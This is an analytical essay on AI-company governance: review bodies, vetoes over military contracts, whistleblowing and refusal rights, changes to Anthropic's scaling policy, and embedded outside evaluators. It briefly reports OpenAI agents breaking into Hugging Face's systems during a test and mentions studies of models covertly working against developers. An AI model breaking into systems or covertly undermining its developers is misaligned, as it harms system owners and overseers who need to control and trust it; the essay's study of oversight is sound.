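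Pressure from a powerful customer is the hardest test for either arrangement. A reviewers' veto can help a chief executive who wants to resist, because a negotiator who cannot concede is hard to bully. A customer that knows the chief executive can override the reviewers will focus its pressure on the chief executive. Hassabis has objected that a governance board would probably not do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency, and also has shares in the company and friends among its leaders.

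Both are partly right. A board can give in, and it can also abolish a review body that opposes it. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two restrictions. Even Turner's shortest review would have taken longer, whether or not the review body had a veto. Anthropic held out because it had already decided what it would refuse and because its chief executive was willing to accept the consequences.

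Whether reviewers can veto a project or only advise against it should depend on the kind of rule the project would break. If reviewers find that a contract crosses a red line, leadership should not be able to override them by arguing that the benefits are large, since the organisation has already decided that no benefit would justify crossing it. The chief executive could still argue that the red line doesn't cover the contract, and a board committee could settle that within a few days. If the line does cover the contract and leaders still want it, they should have to change the red line openly before they sign.

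Most projects will fall under the rule that weighs benefits against harms. For these, recorded advice is better, because reviewers have no special authority to decide how much risk a company should accept for a given benefit. The chief executive should be able to overrule them, but only with a signed explanation that the reviewers and a board committee receive before the step that cannot be undone.

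## Letting researchers object, report and refuse

Suppose a company signs a contract for software that ranks vehicles in drone footage, and three of its engineers have concerns. One doubts that the team has tested the software enough on night-time footage. Another has found that the customer will use it for a purpose the review body never considered. A third believes that software should play no part in choosing targets, however well it works and whoever approved it.

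The engineer who doubts the testing needs a prompt answer from someone who understands the tests. The one who found the undisclosed use needs an investigator from outside the project, and protection from the project's managers during the investigation. The engineer who objects to targeting needs different work. An investigation wouldn't help, because nobody disputes the facts. *Protected refusal* means declining, on stated grounds and without penalty, to work on a project.

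Many people with doubts will keep quiet if their organisation offers only a misconduct hotline, because they would have to make an accusation to get an answer. But if the only option is friendly discussion, a manager can pass off a broken rule as a difference of opinion.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic has a separate process for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who is unsure whether something is a breach can start with an informal enquiry. Formal reports can be named or anonymous, and anonymous ones go through a tool called NAVEX, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The initiative is a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns.

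Employees have some choice over who receives a report. The recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms and keep a record. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate, so directors can notice if investigators are dismissing nearly every report. The company must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk.

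The officer is an awkward choice to investigate breaches, because an employee who reports that a model went into use without a required analysis may be reporting a decision the officer approved. In the version AIWI read in December 2025, reports about the officer's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic has since promised that at least one board member will receive any such report. This is an improvement, but a board member can also be an executive, so requiring one from outside management would be safer. The same rule should apply to any report about a decision the officer approved, so that the employee doesn't have to accuse the officer of anything.

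Anthropic also protects employees who refuse work that they reasonably believe would break the policy, even if they turn out to be wrong. This matters because an employee rarely has all the relevant information.

All of this applies only to breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic told staff that other, unpublished policies cover other kinds of wrongdoing. Even under the scaling policy, a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have nothing to report if the company wrote the required analysis and the right executives approved it.

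### OpenAI and the non-disparagement terms

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, after a dispute over what its former employees could say. According to The Information, the company had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise it, or lose equity they had already earned. The agreement would have bound Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, for life. He refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

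In May 2024, after press coverage, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from theirs, except where the obligation was mutual, according to AIWI. Anthropic also dropped these clauses from its standard agreements. It now promises that no such clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Every company should promise to let people disclose these clauses, because a secret clause can remain in use for years without anyone outside the company objecting.

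In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Neither addressed the complaint, which was about what people could say outside the company.

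The current policy, which OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, covers employees, contractors and interns. It treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A breach of law or company policy, or a workplace hazard | A good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance staff with subject experts |
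| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a rule | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Time limits | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, an update within 30 days | None given |
| Retaliation for raising it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Retaliation for refusing to take part | Forbidden | Not mentioned |

The engineer with doubts about night-time footage could use the safety route without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But Compliance would not have to decide whether the tests were adequate. It could close the matter after finding that the appropriate people had made a business decision, or take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. This limit is reasonable because compliance staff are poorly placed to overrule engineers on a technical question. The engineer should still be able to appeal, but AIWI's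 *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found neither an appeal process nor a direct route to the board committee.

The boundary between the two routes is also unclear. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, which it doesn't formally investigate, but counts *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who learns that a team skipped a required test usually can't tell whether the team did so intentionally. OpenAI would do better to investigate every apparent breach and determine intent afterwards.

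Despite these gaps, AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company. OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the group's thirteen recommendations. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. A few months earlier, xAI had said its policy was private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai had declined to answer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

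A promise not to retaliate is also hard to enforce. Most US technology companies employ people at will, so they can dismiss someone without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that a company's internal policy may give employees no legal right against this. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An organisation can make such cases easier to judge by having someone outside the reporting chain review the dismissal or demotion of anyone who has recently raised a concern, before it takes effect.

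### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees of frontier AI companies a legal right to report. It requires the companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise the monthly updates or quarterly briefings, though the company may provide them in practice.

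The law protects few people and covers few dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies. The law protects "covered employees", whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects warnings of danger only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The engineer worried about night-time footage would probably meet neither condition, because testing image software is not the same job as managing catastrophic risk, and a mistaken strike on one family's car falls far below the threshold. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself, and California's attorney general runs a hotline for these reports.

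EU law protects more people. A 2019 directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers who report breaches of EU law, according to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has already reported the breach and seen no proper action within the legal time limit, or reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act applies these protections to people who report breaches of the Act, from August 2026 according to Longterm Wiki. Britain is no longer in the EU, so DeepMind's London staff depend on British law instead.

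The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI. In May, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would protect anyone who reports a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. Someone who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the case into private arbitration.

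The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and it was still only a proposal in August.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. An employee who had foreseen the danger and warned the government might have had no protection, because it is unclear whether the employee would have been reporting a crime. The bill's wording would cover such a warning. The same "substantial and specific" standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting a danger.

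AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. That objection is weaker against this bill than against a general right to speak, because the bill covers only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company. This limit also means the bill would not have settled Kokotajlo's dispute, because he wanted to be free to warn the public. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find other gaps. The bill might not cover outside evaluators hired to test a company's models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws. Gitau and colleagues campaign for stronger protection, but their claims can be checked against the bill's text.

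Existing law can also leave people unprotected if they follow their employer's advice to raise concerns internally first. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the retaliation provisions of Dodd-Frank, the main financial whistleblower law, do not protect someone who reports only inside the company. AIWI wrote in a December 2025 article that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. That figure overstates the danger of internal channels, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, a company that asks staff to come to it first should tell them what legal protection they may give up, and should pay for an hour with an independent lawyer, because its own lawyers represent the company.

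### Lawful work that breaks no rule

An engineer who objects on moral grounds to a lawful project that breaks no company policy usually has no protection for refusing to work on it. OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but an approved military contract isn't misconduct. Anthropic's protection applies to work that an employee reasonably believes would break its scaling policy. Grassley's bill protects people who give information but has no clause on refusing work. US discrimination law may help a few people, such as a Quaker whose faith forbids war work, because it requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business.

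The engineer can usually still complain. At OpenAI, anyone who believes in good faith that a product could harm people may raise an AI safety concern about it. But if the right executives made the decision with the right information, the reviewers can close the matter, and the engineer's manager can then assign the work again.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21. The participants came from five continents and included staff of non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. They described their own ethical concerns instead of choosing from a list. These concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because of their employers'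 incentives and partly because their own circumstances were insecure.

People with strong concerns may be more likely to answer such a survey, so it cannot show how common these concerns are. It is better evidence of what stops people from acting on them. The problem for many of these engineers was a lack of power, which neither ethics training nor another hotline would give them. For example, an engineer whose visa depends on the job may know what is wrong with a project and still say nothing.

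Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* and found that many did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as within their power or responsibility. Modern systems combine components from many developers, and someone who builds one component may never learn how it is used. A right to refuse is of little use to engineers who don't know what their work is for, so the organisation has to tell them about the customer and the intended use when it assigns them to a project.

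### Asking for a project's status

Alex Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* combines a right to know with a right to leave. Anyone assigned to a government deployment within its scope could ask the review body's staff whether the deployment complied with the red lines, and would get an answer within ten business days. The answer would go only to the person who asked, who could choose whether to share it with managers.

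An employee's question about a deployment could receive one of six answers: compliant, requiring modification, non-compliant with a leadership override, under review, not yet reviewed, or outside the scope of the red lines. If leadership had overridden a finding, the answer would include the red line and whether the chief scientist or the chief executive had authorised the work. The company could not then make staying on the deployment a condition of employment, or treat a request to move as a sign of poor performance. If nobody had reviewed a deployment that might cross a red line, the question would start a review.

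Turner's trigger for refusal is easy to defend to managers. They can't accuse an engineer of inventing a moral objection when the company's own reviewers found that the project broke company rules. The trigger also keeps the number of refusals small.

Turner's scheme has some obvious gaps, though. A deployment could stay classed as "requiring modification" for months, with the changes overdue, and its engineers would have no right to leave. Managers may also guess what an engineer has learned as soon as they ask to move. And the scheme protects only the objections that the red lines anticipate. If the review body found the drone contract compliant because an officer judges each strike, the engineer who rejects all targeting software would have to stay on the contract or risk losing their job.

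Turner also wants a separate channel for reporting suspected breaches, independent of any manager responsible for defence revenue, and an assessment of each report within ten business days. An engineer who suspected that a customer had changed the use could report it there, by name or anonymously, without waiting for a status answer.

### The DeepMind union drive

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have asked for a much broader right. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in May 2026, a week after Google's deal with the Pentagon, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. They wrote to management asking it to recognise both their union and Unite on behalf of about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. The letter gave Google ten working days to agree or enter mediated negotiations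 before the unions began a legal process to compel recognition.

The workers made four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military
- the return of Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics oversight body
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds

Google DeepMind said it had received a letter and that the request was at a very early stage. "At this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionize," a spokesperson said, adding that the company valued constructive dialogue with employees. The company did not address the demands in its reply. Its point about the vote was fair, because only union members had taken part, and 98% of them may be a small share of the 1,000 staff.

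Legal recognition might not get the workers what they want. When British law compels an employer to recognise a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Even if Google were forced to recognise the union, it could therefore decline to discuss military contracts or workers' refusal to take part in projects, unless it had agreed to bargain over more subjects. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the aim was to restore workers' leverage, perhaps through a seat in the company's ethics review or on its board.

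Of the four demands, the right to refuse would cost Google the least. It could grant that right and keep every contract.

### Who stays on the project

A right to refuse spares people from building something they think is wrong. It may also help the organisation keep engineers it spent years training, because they can move to another team instead of resigning. People who know they can leave a project may also speak more frankly while working on it.

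The most serious argument against a right to refuse is that it tends to remove the people who were watching a project most closely. Suppose three members of a ten-person team have misgivings. Each of them has a 30% chance of reporting a serious problem that arises, and each of the other seven has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one person reports it is 84%. If the three move away and people without misgivings replace them, it falls to 65%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores colleagues' influence on one another, but the direction seems right. Leadership may also find the quieter team easier to manage.

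When objectors leave a project, the organisation should replace the scrutiny it loses rather than keep people on work they find abhorrent. Many of them would resign anyway, or stay and say nothing. Each person who moves could give the review body a short confidential note about their concerns, and the body could audit a project more closely after several people have left it. Some of those who left might also agree to test the system or review its safeguards, though others will want no further involvement.

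Managers also have practical objections. A small team may depend on one specialist, whose refusal would stop the project. Colleagues have to take over the work, and someone might claim a moral objection to get out of a dull project. A notice period of two to four weeks, with a proper handover, would address most of these problems. A project that can't continue without one person is already at risk if that person resigns or has a long illness.

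Someone who objects should only have to state the ground in a written sentence and accept whatever comparable work is available. A hearing to test their sincerity isn't worth holding, because it would take time and favour articulate people over others with equally strong beliefs. One fair limit is that someone who knowingly takes a job on a weapons programme can't expect to keep it while refusing its main task. This only holds if recruiters are honest about the work. An engineer who joined to work on image recognition and later finds that the customer is an army should have the full right to refuse.

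Comparable work has to mean work at the same pay and grade, and a manager outside the project should do the person's next performance review. In a university, the person in the weakest position is usually a doctoral student whose supervisor runs the project and pays the stipend. A right to refuse does little to protect that student unless the department guarantees other funding and another supervisor.

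## Keeping the arrangement in force

Red lines, review bodies and approval gates are easy to lose, and leaders can usually get rid of one without formally abolishing it. A doctoral student's guarantee of other funding is just as easy to lose, because the department can drop it in its next budget.

Organisations can rewrite a rule, as Google did when it replaced its list of banned applications in 2025, or keep the rule and narrow what it covers. Anthropic (2026), a public log of changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, records a change to a footnote in May 2025. Before the change, Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models had to protect against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model's weights. Anthropic first applied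 the standard to a model that same month. The change may have been realistic, since it is very hard to protect a secret from the experts who work on it, but the timing makes it look as if the company fitted the standard to what it had managed to build.

Vacancies can make a rule unworkable even when its text hasn't changed. Turner's draft framework requires six of seven votes to send a surveillance contract to the board, so two vacancies would prevent any such contract from reaching it.

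Budget cuts are even harder to see. If the organisation that needs 280 hours a year to review 28 flagged proposals allows its reviewers only 140, they can give each proposal five hours instead of ten, but the annual report will still show 28 reviews. Deadlines similarly weaken the review of individual projects when reviewers receive a file on Thursday for a Friday launch and leaders promise to finish the review afterwards.

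### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It grouped models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, and included the promise to pause if the next level's safeguards were not ready. GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers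 took the promise to be unconditional. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them. Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons in a post and credited the old policy with some successes, such as better filters against requests about biological weapons. But the policy's thresholds had turned out far vaguer than the company expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards were also more than any single company could build. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security level,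 meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

The vague thresholds are a weaker reason for changing the policy than they seem, because they did not stop Anthropic from applying its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. By Anthropic's own account, the vagueness mainly hurt its attempts to persuade other companies and governments to act. A much better reason is that a company cannot build some safeguards alone, although a critic can reply that a promise to pause is meant for exactly that situation.

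The treatment of AI research is harder to defend. The old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to be confident of this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the duty to show that the risks were acceptable. It kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, at which point Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its published Frontier Safety Roadmap. Much of the analysis continued, because the company had already committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5,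 and it published one for Opus 4.6.

GovAI first reacted negatively to the rewrite but viewed it more favourably after closer study. In its view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the footnote, or dropped it and explained why. Using the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. GovAI therefore preferred an open repeal, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. It also welcomed the new Risk Reports and a promise to match rivals' safeguards where these work better at a comparable cost. It still worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic, which still sets its own goals, "will effectively be grading its own homework". GovAI adds that if the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

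Openly repealing a promise is better than quietly invoking a footnote to it. But a promise that depends on what rivals do should state that condition in its main text, where staff can weigh it before they rely on the promise.

Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day Hegseth gave it until the end of the week to drop its military red lines, which it kept. Refusing a customer loses that customer's business and perhaps that of some of its suppliers, whereas honouring a commitment to pause would stop the company's main work while its rivals carried on.

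Just before its stock-market flotation in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the new policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story.

### Staff pressure at Google

Employees can sometimes preserve a rule that leaders want to drop, or persuade leaders to adopt one they didn't want. Google's staff succeeded in 2018 over Project Maven but failed in 2026 over a classified contract with the Pentagon.

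| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 by June | About 250 on an internal petition, then about 1,000 on an open letter by early May |
| Resignations | At least a dozen | Two that Turner knows of, including his own |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue | Google signed the contract and kept it |

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames the labour market and Google's own precautions. She says layoffs have made staff easier to replace, and companies think AI may replace some of them altogether. She also says Google cracked down on internal communication after Maven, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some employees had not heard of the 2026 letter.

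Turner thinks leverage has become concentrated in a few people. When he planned his campaign, he judged that Google would ignore a hundred departing research engineers but might listen to ten who were hard to replace, or to one, so he focused on Jeff Dean.

Google also had more to lose in 2026 by giving in to its employees. The government had not punished it for leaving Maven, but by April 2026 the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing the terms that Google was offered, and several competitors had accepted them. This difference probably mattered more than the number of signatures, and a petition with four thousand might also have failed in 2026, but two cases are too few to separate the explanations.

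The pressure of 2026 did have some effect on the Pentagon. Turner cites press reports that officials there hesitated to rely on Google, fearing it might back out again, because it had withdrawn in 2018 and several of its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

In 2018, Google employees won a list of banned applications but no say in how the company could change it. The list lasted less than seven years, and by the time Google changed it, the employees had less bargaining power. Staff with leverage would benefit from negotiating how a rule can be amended as well as the rule itself.

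### Trust or structure

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 after promising that its technology would never serve military purposes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later tried to give the laboratory a separate legal form under a partly independent board, but Sundar Pichai refused. According to Turner, whose critical account this paragraph follows, Hassabis then concluded that mutual trust and a say in decisions would achieve more than a governance board, which he expected to fail in a crisis.

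This approach has several advantages. Nobody can write rules for every contract, and an executive who takes part in the discussions hears about a deal early and can change its terms before anyone has to vote. A colleague the chief executive trusts may also have more influence than a committee whose findings the chief executive resents.

Turner responds by looking at what Hassabis's seat at the table has produced. He had that seat for the Pentagon contract, and its limits on weapons and surveillance are not binding. Turner grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse. But the main difficulty with relying on trust is that outsiders can't tell an executive who fought hard and lost from one who never objected. A written finding and a signed override would let them distinguish the two.

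His own framework also needs trust at the start, when the chief scientist appoints the review body. After that, its reports and contract clauses are supposed to work even if the chief scientist loses interest.

Anthropic's record gives some support to each side. The company had a written policy, an officer in charge of it, a board and a Trust, and it still gave up its promise to pause. Its military red lines survived largely because of its chief executive, but they were also written into a usage policy and contracts, so the Pentagon had to demand their removal openly, and everyone could see who refused. Formal policies and oversight are most useful for making decisions visible, but an organisation still needs someone willing to make the right decision.

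### Making a rule hard to drop

Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most new versions of its policy, so anyone can see what changed. But it published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and announced at least the first four on the day they took effect. Staff would have more chance to object if changes that loosen a rule could not take effect until 30 days after publication. Changes that tighten a rule could still apply at once.

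Under Turner's framework, leaders could dissolve the review body only after giving notice and disclosing exactly which findings of non-compliance were still outstanding. An executive who wanted to close the body because of an awkward finding would therefore have to publicise that finding first. Other organisations could copy this condition, and it would also suit changes to a rule. Leaders would have to list every current project that breaks the old version but would comply with the new one.

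GovAI suggests that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. A fixed budget covers less of the work as the workload grows, so guaranteeing a set number of hours for each flagged project protects a review body better. Publishing how often leaders override the body's advice also helps, because a sudden rise shows that they have stopped following it.

Executives should need the board's approval to loosen a rule that binds them. GovAI proposes a similar requirement for releases, with the board approving any model above a set level of ability. Board approval is a modest protection because directors often agree with their chief executive, but it puts more people on record as responsible for the decision and leaves minutes.

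An internal audit can find breaches that nobody reported. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in technique, but it dealt with the other three shortfalls at least partly by changing or clarifying the policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, reasonably explaining that rushing makes tests worse. Still, an auditor should report a breach to the board before the people who committed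 it propose a new rule, because otherwise each audit may end with a looser standard.

Each year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer can confirm that a report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but a report that met those requirements would still pass if its conclusion were unsound.

Outside review of the Risk Reports goes further, because the reviewers examine the reasoning. Version 3.0 requires this review only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable". A highly capable model is one that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve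 the reviewers. This is an improvement, because Anthropic can no longer avoid a review just by deciding that the conditions are not met.

Anthropic has also arranged reviews before its rules required them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its staff saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

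The next report showed why such access matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because the policy threshold, as of April, was a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

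### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

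In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that they had found most informative. It did so to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they must take on trust.

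In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that METR could not do the job. Gyges's reasons were that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that some of its people, as METR itself acknowledges, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges is right about authority, and METR differs in this from a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot dismiss. But METR has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, which is evidence against the idea that social ties have silenced it.

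Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That would help with the staff shortage. But Accenture also helps companies adopt AI, so it has an interest in good relations with developers.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors with narrower assignments.

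| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
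| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms, including that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but may not publish results about it. This is a serious limit, because the public has no other way to learn about such models. The complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take a dispute. Other companies should adopt this arrangement, because it lets directors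 read what is redacted from the public version.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits essential to the agreement. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

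Access to employees is the most disputed limit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who suspects that managers are hiding something is unlikely to speak on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors but considers the programme well short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

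The assignments at OpenAI all concern how models behave and how the company monitors them. Nobody has asked the four assessors to examine a military contract or to check whether leaders recorded their overrides. Anthropic, however, expects its embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator with that task and an employee's access could compare a list of signed contracts with the review body's files in a few days.

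### Measuring whether it works

An organisation should also track a few figures of its own. Each can improve for a bad reason, so it helps to know beforehand what evidence would reveal this.

*Late cancellations* are projects that the organisation stops after a contract, a training run or a public announcement. Early review should make them rarer, but they also become rarer if reviewers stop objecting once a project is under way. The organisation should therefore also count the serious problems that reviewers find at each approval gate. If late cancellations and late findings fall while early findings rise, the early review is probably working. If all three fall, someone should check a random sample of files.

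Organisations usually report time to decision as a median, which hides the cases that matter most. Suppose reviewers decide 24 of 28 projects in five days and the other four in 60. The median is five days and the mean about 13, but the four slow projects are probably the contentious ones. The figures may also omit projects still awaiting a decision. It is better to publish the longest wait and the number of open cases, and to count from the day a team first submits its file, so that reviewers cannot shorten the figure by calling files incomplete.

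Overrides can be rare because leaders respect their reviewers, or because the reviewers have learned which findings leaders will accept. The number of adverse findings helps to distinguish the two. A body that made eight adverse findings, of which leaders overrode two, is working better than one that made none. Once a year, an auditor could also give outside specialists a few old files with the verdicts removed and check whether they reach the same conclusions.

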